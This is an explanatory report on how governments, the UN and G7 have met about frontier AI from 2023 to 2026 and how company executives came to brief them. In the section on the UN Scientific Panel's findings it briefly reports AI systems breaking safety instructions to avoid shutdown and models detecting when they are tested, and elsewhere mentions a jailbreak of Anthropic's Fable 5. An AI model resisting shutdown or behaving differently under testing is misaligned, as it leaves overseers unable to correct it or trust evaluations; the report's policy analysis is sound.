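# AI summits, the United Nations and the role of company executives in briefing governments

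## How governments meet about AI and how company leaders get a seat

International meetings on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began in 2023. The UN Security Council discussed the subject that July, and in November Britain held the first dedicated summit, at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India have since held summits too. Over the same three years, AI also reached the agenda of the G7 (seven wealthy democracies), the UN General Assembly, and meetings between the presidents of the United States and China. Company executives have attended many of these gatherings, at first mostly as guests. By September 2026, the heads of two rival AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, were addressing the Security Council.

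Governments worry most about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term also extends to the companies that build them. A system that was at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) uses "advanced AI" for nearly the same thing, but also includes specialised systems that match or exceed the most powerful ones in existence.

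### Why governments need the companies

Very few organisations can build frontier AI because it takes enormous computing power. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN's Scientific Panel, a 40-member body that assesses evidence on AI. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent, which leaves about 10 per cent for all other countries. Most governments at these meetings have no frontier AI company in their own country and few legal ways to make a foreign one disclose anything.

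Even the US government relies on companies' consent to examine their AI models, though it can learn a good deal this way. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. A separate government centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models under agreements with the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI followed in May 2026. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the access given under the order will be used in those tests at all.

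The speed of AI development makes governments more dependent on companies for information. The Scientific Panel estimated that the length or difficulty of the software tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) can manage doubles every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. At that rate, it doubles roughly two to three times between annual summits. The people with current knowledge mostly work for the developers, or for firms that have had a bad experience with a developer's product. For example, Clément Delangue, co-founder of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council in September 2026 how his company had fought off an attack by AI agents, according to RMF24's Polish news report *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

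Governments have sources of information besides AI companies. The Scientific Panel draws on academics from all five UN regions, and Britain and the United States set up their own testing institutes around the time of the first summits. These sources make governments less dependent on the companies, but some dependence remains because outside experts mostly work from what developers publish or let them test.

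### Dedicated summits

The AI Summit Series has had four meetings so far: Bletchley Park (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). Switzerland is the next host. The series has no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff. The host government chooses the theme, circulates the draft text, finds the money and decides whom to invite, including company executives.

Velasco and colleagues, whose policy memo drew on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, thought this looseness had served the series well. Governments could meet quickly and often, and could use one meeting to prepare the next. At Seoul, for example, they got companies to promise risk-management frameworks in time for Paris. But Velasco and colleagues also worried that the summits depended heavily on the host's ability to organise a complicated event at short notice, and that later hosts might not know as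 much about AI safety as the early ones did. They proposed a small team that would stay on from summit to summit, and a "troika" of the previous, current and next hosts to set a multi-year agenda. Under their proposal, the leading AI companies would join the countries most advanced in AI in a core track on the most powerful systems. If only states could be members, the companies would sit as observers.

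The summit series has no rules, so each host is free to shape its own meeting, most visibly by choosing the subject. Britain kept to the safety of the most advanced systems. France added the future of work and culture. India wanted "demonstrable impact" and held panels on AI in finance, healthcare and agriculture. The final declaration in India left out frontier AI altogether, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy.

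### Standing bodies

A standing body already has members and a meeting schedule before anyone proposes AI as a topic. The G7, the least formal of these bodies, has no permanent staff, but its seven member countries take turns holding the presidency and their leaders meet every year. The country holding the presidency can invite outsiders, and in June 2026 France had AI executives join the leaders for a working lunch in Évian.

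The UN General Assembly has 193 member states with one vote each. It created both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, a forum on AI governance open to every member. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, after six months of consultations that brought in more than 1,500 written submissions. Companies attend as one constituency among several, alongside academics, civil society groups and technical bodies, so an executive there competes with many other voices. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, while the Scientific Panel has three years.

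Executives are members in their own right of one UN forum, the AI for Good Global Commission. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, launched it in July 2026 with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. Its members, about 44 in all, include heads of state, heads of UN agencies, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The commission's declared priority is the 2.2 billion people who still lack an internet connection. Membership gives a company regular contact with presidents but no obvious say over rules for frontier AI.

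### State visits and leaders' meetings

When two leaders meet, their governments settle the agenda, the guests and what each side publishes afterwards. No outsider chairs the meeting, and there is no official record that both sides must accept. Each government issues its own account, sometimes after a delay. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and a day later CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that the White House had yet to release its account.

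The Shenzhen meeting between Trump and Xi was their third of 2026, after Beijing in May and Washington in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. It was an hour's talk on the margins of a summit of Pacific economies, not a state visit. The Washington meeting was more ceremonial and included a White House dinner on 24 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) lists Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among the guests. Dinner guests have no slot on the agenda and leave no transcript, but they spend an evening in the same room as both presidents, which no UN procedure offers.

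### How the Security Council admits a briefer

The Security Council is the UN body with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are permanent, and the other ten serve two-year terms. The presidency passes to another member each month.

The Security Council has only ever had provisional rules of procedure. *Chapter I* of those rules lets the president call a meeting whenever he thinks it necessary and requires him to call one when any member asks. Sievers and Daws write in *The Procedure of the UN Security Council* that, in practice, a president holds a formally requested meeting unless all the members agree that it should not take place. So any of the fifteen members can bring AI before the Council. Governments have usually waited for their own month as president and made AI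 the main event, as Britain did in July 2023, the United States in December 2024, South Korea in September 2025 and France in September 2026. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) describes the South Korean meeting as the "signature event" of that presidency. Members also host informal sessions known as Arria-formula meetings. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one on AI and hate speech in December 2023.

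An executive can join a Security Council meeting under rule 39, which allows the Council to invite UN officials or "other persons, whom it considers competent for the purpose", to supply information or other assistance. The president proposes the names at the start of the meeting, and the guests take their seats if nobody objects. They serve as briefers, people who inform a government body but have no vote in it.

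If a member objects, the Council votes on the invitation. Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains that a procedural decision, such as an invitation, passes with nine votes in favour even if a permanent member votes "no". Neither the United States nor China could therefore veto a briefer. Seven members acting together could keep one out by voting against or abstaining, because abstentions do not count towards the nine.

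This has happened very rarely. Sievers and Daws, writing in October 2020, counted three rejections under rule 39 in the Council's whole history:

- In 1981 France, Britain and the United States wanted to hear a party from Namibia, which South Africa then occupied. The invitation got six votes.
- In 2018 Russia proposed Elena Kravchenko, whom Western members regarded as a representative of an illegal separatist entity in eastern Ukraine. Only Russia voted for her.
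- In October 2020 Russia, as president, proposed José Bustani, a former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, for a meeting on Syria. Three members voted in favour, six against, and six abstained.

In the last case, the Russian ambassador read Bustani's text aloud as part of his own national statement, which infuriated his French colleague. A determined president can get a message into the record even after losing the vote on whether to let the speaker give the briefing.

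The objections in these cases concerned political recognition (in 1981 and 2018) or competence. Bustani's opponents said he had left his post years before the Syrian file opened. Neither objection would be easy to raise against the head of a frontier AI company, who knows the product and does not represent a breakaway territory. A stronger objection would be that company heads have a financial interest in the outcome, but rule 39 requires speakers to be competent and does not require them to be independent. The government that holds the chair that month therefore chooses the speakers. Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published on the eve of South Korea's meeting, listed the expected speakers as the UN Secretary-General and two academics. A year later, France chose one academic and three company leaders.

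### What the Council can produce

After the speeches, the Council may adopt a text. The strongest is a resolution, which needs nine of the fifteen votes and fails if any permanent member vetoes it by voting against. A permanent member that dislikes a draft can also abstain and let it pass. The resolution is the only form of decision that the provisional rules recognise, according to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2012). Under the UN Charter, all member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so a resolution creates a legal duty if it decides something, but not if it only urges or invites.

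For a presidential statement, the Security Council's members negotiate a text until nobody objects, and the president reads it out at a public meeting. A press statement is a lesser version that the president reads to journalists. The United Nations' *Major types of actions taken by the Security Council* gives consensus as the usual procedure for both. Consensus is in one way harder to achieve than avoiding a veto, because any of the fifteen members can hold up a statement, while only the five permanent members can block a resolution alone.

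Lawyers disagree about whether a presidential statement from the UN Security Council can be legally binding. CFR Education's teaching guide *Boko Haram in Nigeria in 2017 (UNSC)* gives the common view, that it does not bind anyone. Sievers and Daws argue that legal force depends on content rather than format, so a presidential statement in mandatory language would bind as a resolution does. The disagreement still has little practical importance for AI, because a statement that set mandatory rules would need the assent of the United States, which told the Council in September 2026 that it opposed any global regulatory body.

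A meeting can also end with no text, leaving only a record of who said what, as France's session in September 2026 did. *Aware but Unwired*, published that month by the NYU Center on International Cooperation, gives a reason to expect more sessions like it. The Security Council has heard repeated warnings about AI but still has no regular access to technical expertise on it, and the permanent members do not agree enough to create a dedicated subsidiary body. The paper instead recommends recurring briefings, without which each Council president starts over with a new list of speakers.

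### Five kinds of outcome

Summits, standing bodies and state visits all generate a great many words. To compare their results it helps to sort them into five kinds, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Remarks.* Participants state their positions, and the meeting itself leaves nothing else behind.
2. *A declaration.* Governments endorse a text that creates no legal duty.
3. *A voluntary commitment.* A company or a government promises to do something that no law makes it do.
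4. *A standing body.* Governments set up a forum, panel or organisation with members and a mandate that outlast the meeting.
5. *A binding obligation that someone verifies.* A state or a company takes on a duty under international or national law, and somebody else checks compliance.

The ranking is based on how much participants can be held to after the meeting. In a declaration, signatories usually state general beliefs or intentions, whereas a commitment specifies who will do what. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, companies promised to define levels of risk they would regard as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. Outsiders can check whether a company has published such thresholds, and IAPS found that several signatories had not yet published the frameworks they had promised.

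Ranking a standing body above a commitment is more debatable. A forum doesn't bind anyone, and a precise promise that a company keeps does more than a forum that lapses after two meetings. The argument for ranking the body higher is that its mandate requires it to discuss the subject again on a fixed date, even if the next host isn't interested in it.

The top rank requires both a legal duty and checks that it is being met. People usually cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model, because its inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In New Delhi, Altman proposed a similar body for AI, returning to an idea OpenAI had raised in 2023.

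Remarks, at the bottom of the scale, may deserve a little more credit than they get. The NYU Center on International Cooperation argues that states slowly build customary international law when they repeat phrases such as "meaningful human control" across Council debates and Assembly resolutions. Customary law is unwritten and grows from what states do and believe they are bound to do. The mechanism is real, but it depends on states saying much the same thing. The United States and China, which have nine-tenths of the computing power in that UN count, disagreed in September 2026. The American representative warned against new global structures, and the Chinese ambassador called for stronger regulatory frameworks.

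### The meetings from Bletchley Park to Shenzhen

The main meetings of the three years sort as follows. Where one meeting had results of two kinds, both appear.

| Date | Meeting and host or chair | Executives' part | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Park summit, UK | Guests | Declaration |
| May 2024 | Seoul summit, South Korea | Signatories | Declaration; voluntary commitment |
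| Dec 2024 | Security Council, US in the chair | One company scientist briefed | Remarks |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit, France | Guests alongside heads of state | Declaration |
| Sept 2025 | Security Council, South Korea in the chair | None among the listed briefers | Remarks |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi summit, India | Speakers and signatories | Declaration; voluntary commitment |
| June 2026 | G7 at Évian, France | Working lunch with leaders | Declaration |
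| July 2026 | Global Dialogue in Geneva, UN | One group among many | Standing body |
| July 2026 | AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva, UN telecoms agency | Members | Standing body |
| July 2026 | World AI Conference in Shanghai, China | Exhibitors | Standing body (29 states signed) |
| Sept 2026 | Security Council, France in the chair | Three company leaders briefed | Remarks |
| Sept 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Washington, US | Dinner guests | Voluntary commitment |
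| Nov 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen, China | Separate business summit | Remarks |

The Shanghai conference counts as a standing body because 29 countries signed an agreement there to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Chinese project. In Washington, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports, Trump and Xi agreed to create a line of communication about AI dangers. This counts as a voluntary commitment because it is a promise between governments until officials use the line. In Shenzhen, they agreed to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries in general. On AI itself, 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian newspaper report, records only statements, in which Xi asked for coordination on security risks and Trump asked for wider cooperation.

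No row reaches the fifth kind.

### From guests to briefers

At Bletchley Park, the host invited company heads to a meeting of governments. Six months later, in Seoul, the companies put their names to a document of their own, and from then on they were parties to the summits' results as well as attendees. In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended alongside more than 20 heads of state. The lunch at Évian, the commission in Geneva, the Security Council and the White House dinner all followed that year, within about four months of one another.

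Company speakers had briefed the Security Council on AI before September 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, briefed its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at the American session in December 2024. By September 2026, the company speakers were more senior and there were more of them. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) listed four briefers for the French session: Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Scientific Panel; Altman; and, by video link, Amodei and Delangue. The growth was not steady, since South Korea had chosen academics the year before.

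Executives had closer access to governments in New Delhi, but IAPS judged the commitments developers made there a retreat from those made in Seoul. The New Delhi commitments concerned anonymised data on how people use AI and better testing in many languages. Yet at the same summit, Altman said that early forms of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, might be a couple of years away.

Company leaders still have no vote in any of the intergovernmental bodies, and the next host or president could withdraw any seat they hold outside the commission in Geneva.

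## The case for a forum open to every state

Attendance at the meetings of the past three years has been almost entirely by invitation, and most countries learn the outcome afterwards. People who want AI governed through the United Nations begin with this complaint. The best known is António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Yoshua Bengio and many developing states make much the same argument. They argue that AI's harms cross borders, that countries with no AI companies suffer them too, and that rules made without those countries lack legitimacy.

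### Harms that cross borders

In June, the United Nations (2026) wrote of AI's opportunities and risks that "no country can address either alone." Cybersecurity shows why most clearly, because the whole world runs much the same software. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described what advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, did within a few weeks of testing that spring. One model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. Another used publicly known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, to build reliable attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. A criminal with such a model could attack a hospital in any country.

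Every country may not need to take part. If a few companies in two countries build the dangerous models, those two governments could in principle stop the harm at its source, and a smaller meeting would reach agreement faster.

That reply works less well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall such a model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards. The Panel lists developers of open-weight models in the United Arab Emirates, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea as well as in the United States, China and Europe. Even when a developer restricts access to a model, each country must still handle its own defence. The developers of the new cyber models gave access only to selected organisations, so everyone else had the same vulnerable software without the tool for finding its flaws.

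### Countries that use AI but do not build it

The second premise has the most direct evidence. The Panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The Panel also cites an estimate that abusers in 11 countries of the global South have made sexualised deepfakes from pictures of 1.2 million children.

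Dependence on a foreign supplier is a further risk. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce compelled Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They note that US officials imposed and reversed it at their own discretion, with no process set out in law. Other governments had no formal say in either decision, although people in their countries used the models.

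The premise holds less well for jobs. The Panel cites an International Monetary Fund analysis which found that jobs in emerging and developing economies are less exposed to AI. The finding is uncertain because most of the research covers rich, English-speaking countries.

Poorer countries also have much to gain from AI. In India, it has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness. The screening saved patients' sight because a care network already existed to treat them. A health minister who reads that may well conclude that their country's main problem is too little AI.

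### Rules that others write

The Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development agency that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. At the launch of the Panel's report, Bengio said that countries without frontier models had no chance of managing the challenge individually, according to an automatic UN transcript.

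The absence of 118 states matters to the other 75 partly for reasons of fairness, since people ought to have some say in rules that affect them. It also matters because many governments would have to help enforce any rules on AI. Their police would pursue fraudsters, their regulators would report incidents, and countries with large data centres might have to admit inspectors. A government that did not help write a rule has less reason to spend money enforcing it.

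Even a legitimate forum cannot force states to follow its rules, though. If the other 191 members agreed on a rule, the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, could ignore it. Guterres's reply was to warn at the launch that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and people have over the outcome.

Bengio reasoned that other countries will catch up if AI progress levels off soon, but that the gap will widen if it continues at its present exponential rate, and the leaders' economic and military advantage could become "a tool of domination". Countries with little leverage today would then have even less. This is a good reason to start early, but it gives the leading states no particular reason to listen.

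More than 200 public figures, including Bengio, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which was launched in September 2025 during the General Assembly's annual gathering of leaders. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate, announced it at the UN. The signatories wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 to prohibit certain AI behaviors and uses, with robust enforcement. Their examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human approval.

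Governments can agree on what to forbid even when they disagree about what AI is for, which is one advantage prohibitions have over broader rules. But prohibitions also need precise definitions and somebody to check compliance, so they take much longer to negotiate than a declaration. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, six weeks before the deadline, no international meeting had produced a binding prohibition of this kind.

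### The two bodies under resolution 79/325

The UN's existing arrangements are far more modest. The General Assembly created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue through its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and present it at the Dialogue. Neither body can adopt rules. The Dialogue meets for up to two days each year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, choose its main topics and write a summary afterwards.

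Both bodies' mandates also exclude military AI, so they cannot take up a ban on AI control of nuclear weapons, which is probably the easiest red line to defend. The Assembly gave them no budget of their own either. The UN Secretariat supports them from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily.

### How the Panel came together

Guterres had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people, whom the Assembly then appointed. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff could not serve. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates and a term from February 2026 to February 2029. The 40 members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs.

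The consensus of the previous August did not extend to the appointments. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reported that the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Russia, China and Washington's European allies voted in favour. Even so, 72 of the 193 members did not take part in the vote.

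The Panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half, and that its figures ran only to May. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) takes six to seven years over each cycle of reports, which leaves time for extensive review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. An AI panel on that schedule would describe systems that were no longer in use, but a faster one has less time for review. Ressa described the text as the minimum that all 40 members could accept, "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

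### What the Panel found

The Panel reported that AI abilities are improving faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be very hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The tests are also getting less reliable, because some models have memorised the answers and some can detect when they are being tested.

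A few companies make most of the important decisions. In 2025, private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models. Institutions in the United States produced 59 of these models, those in China 35 and those in the rest of the world 13.

The Panel's most serious warning is about loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that the gap between abilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes".

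All this puts governments in what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma. They can act now on weak evidence, or wait for strong evidence and risk being too late. The Panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument already in use, from binding laws to codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

### Why it makes no recommendations

Several reporters at the launch found it odd that scientists would raise such an alarm and then decline to say what to do. An AFP correspondent pressed the comparison with climate change, saying that the IPCC had spent its early decades explaining the science and "it didn't work".

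Bengio answered that evidence and preferences are different, and that mixing them weakens the evidence. He pointed to the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. People who had experienced it had advised the Panel to keep science separate from policy and leave policy to the Dialogue. Ressa added that a report without prescriptions is usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

The reasoning is sound but has limits. It did not persuade the United States, which voted against the Panel before the Panel had written anything. But China and Russia voted in favour, and it is hard to imagine either supporting a body that could tell them how to regulate their companies.

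A Reuters reporter suggested to Bengio that poorer countries would need some broader joint initiative, since none could cope alone. "I didn't say it, but yeah," he replied. The report calls platforms for structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and describes a UN platform as one promising option that would complement the existing summits. This comes close to a cautious recommendation, but the Panel did not claim that the UN should replace the other venues.

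### Doubts about the Panel's independence

Not giving advice protects the Panel only if people trust its evidence. Tucker and colleagues, writing in Tech Policy Press a week after the launch, argued that the report gave people too little reason to trust it. The Panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth), but did not disclose how much each gave or on what conditions. It published no declarations of members' interests. Its secretariat is part of a UN office that has its own policy aims.

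These critics are not hostile to the project. Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, and the article states that the gaps are not evidence of capture. The Assembly required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so, but it did not require anyone to publish the disclosures. That part of the problem would be easy to fix, and the European Medicines Agency already keeps a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

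Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments filter the Panel's findings, as they do when they approve the IPCC's summary line by line. The Panel's report partly answers this by stating that the members had full discretion over the content. UN rules also forbid them to take instructions from any government. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the bloc of developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative guidance over the Panel and more say in nominations, but richer countries refused during the negotiations. Some of the states with the most to gain from independent evidence were therefore less keen to keep governments at a distance from the Panel.

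The more serious criticism is that the Panel relies on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them, even though it warns against letting developers assess their own products. It had little choice while developers control access to their systems. But it could have stated how confident it was in each finding and where members disagreed. Tucker and colleagues are right that reporting only "broad consensus" among 40 experts hides useful information.

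### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue opened on 6 July. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists one hour that day for the Panel to present its report, then two hours of high-level government statements and an hour for companies, academics and civil society. The thematic sessions covered four subjects: AI's opportunities and wider implications; the divide between countries with and without AI; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight.

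Attendance was good but not universal. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, about twice as many countries came as the 75 that take part in the major discussions elsewhere. Attending a two-day meeting is a much weaker kind of participation, but several participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called the Dialogue the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance.

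In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, which drew about 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

This is awkward for Guterres and Bengio's case. They argue that every state needs a voice because every state faces the dangers, but governments, when asked, give something else top priority. The two priorities overlap, since a government without technical staff cannot check whether a model is safe, and the Panel counts the ability to govern AI as one form of capacity. In practice they still compete for money and for time on a two-day agenda. If most members of a forum lack data centres, it will spend much of its time discussing them. Its supporters could fairly reply that a representative forum should reflect its members' priorities.

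### Was it only talk?

Some participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise complained, with some justification, that the Geneva meeting had been abstract. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran co-chair, had spoken beforehand of a process that would produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs listing four areas of "emerging convergence". The first, as UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces it, is that AI holds great promise provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks, which no government is likely to dispute.

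Guterres brought specific proposals, including a child safety pledge and a target for all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue has no mandate to discuss.

In the Dialogue's defence, the Assembly asked the first session only for a summary. But the co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, must hold negotiations between governments on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result would still be a declaration at most, but governments would have to argue over its wording, which would bring their disagreements into the open.

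The resolution says that the Dialogue will meet annually, but the Assembly has not scheduled a meeting after the one in New York. The future of both the Dialogue and the Panel depends on a review in the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. This deadline might help participants focus in New York, but it also gives opponents a convenient moment to let both lapse.

The United States is the most likely opponent. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. An adviser at that level cannot commit her government to much. The EU's statement also came from an official rather than a politician, but the EU had voted for the Panel and asked in Geneva for a credible scientific baseline. President Trump, by contrast, rejects global control of AI altogether. China backs the UN process but is also building its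 own organisation, WAICO.

This objection is the hardest to answer, because most frontier AI companies are American. Participants in the July discussion agreed that any forum would do better with the United States engaged. They doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models. One speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, whereas Guterres had asked in Geneva for a global system of governance.

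## The case for leading democracies and companies setting standards together

If no forum can do much about frontier AI without the United States, one answer is to start with the United States and its allies. A few friendly governments would agree how to test the most capable models, with the companies taking part, and other countries could join later. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each argued for a version of this on 17 June 2026, at a lunch that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted for them and the G7 leaders in Évian.

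### Why a small group

A testing standard works only if the developers of frontier AI follow it, and most of them are in the United States or China. If the United States and a few allies agreed on a standard, it would cover most frontier models outside China. Having another hundred countries sign would make the standard more legitimate but would add few models.

The developers also know things that governments do not. They work with a model for months before its release, and afterwards they can see how people try to misuse it. Officials who wrote a test without them might measure the wrong thing, or something that mattered for earlier models but no longer does.

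Small groups also tend to agree faster. The first Global Dialogue took six months of consultations and ended in a summary by its co-chairs. The G7's leaders already have much in common. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto argued that all of them, including Trump, wanted to stop China from winning the race in AI and quantum computing.

Such a group could agree on whose tests to trust. *G7 France*, a publication for the summit, urged the leaders to accept each other's pre-release assessments of high-risk AI agents. A company would go through one assessment, and the other governments would rely on the result instead of repeating it. Seven allies might be willing to admit products based on another government's assessment, but the UN's 193 member states would not. *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, the G7's network of think tanks, went further and proposed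 that like-minded economies jointly develop, evaluate and govern advanced models.

The phrase "leading democracies" overstates most G7 members' position in AI, though. Nearly eight in ten of the AI companies founded in G7 countries in 2025 were American, according to Stanford University figures cited by Fortune (2026). The other six members would be agreeing to standards mainly as customers, and five days before the lunch they learned how weak that position can be.

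### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's most advanced models. The ban applied in the United States and abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

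The US government's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor software flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no frontier developer could release new ones. It accepted, however, that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in statute.

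The dispute is one of the better arguments for common standards, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Anthropic suspects that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If so, somebody has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before a model is taken off the market. The government and the company had no agreed test for this, so each applied its own.

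Washington lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day, but when the G7 leaders met, both models were still off and nobody knew for how long. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said he would challenge anyone to find a more trusted partner than Europe, according to Bertuzzi's *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". In a Dublin speech on his way to the summit, he said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI", according to Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026).

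### Lunch in Évian

France invited 12 technology executives, The National (2026) reported. Five came from American companies: Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Marc Benioff of Salesforce. The rest ran smaller firms, one from each of seven other countries:

- Cohere (Canada)
- Mistral AI (France)
- Black Forest Labs (Germany)
- Domyn (Italy)
- Sakana AI (Japan)
- Synthesia (Britain)
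- Sarvam AI (India)

Constantin (2026) reports in *AI rivals Altman, Amodei, Hassabis head to G7 summit* that Macron invited Altman personally. Tanner and colleagues see the guest list as a continuation of French strategy since the 2025 Paris summit, which also put market leaders next to heads of state. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) finds that one company per country was chosen also because no G7 member wanted to depend on the United States, and each brought a firm that might one day make this unnecessary.

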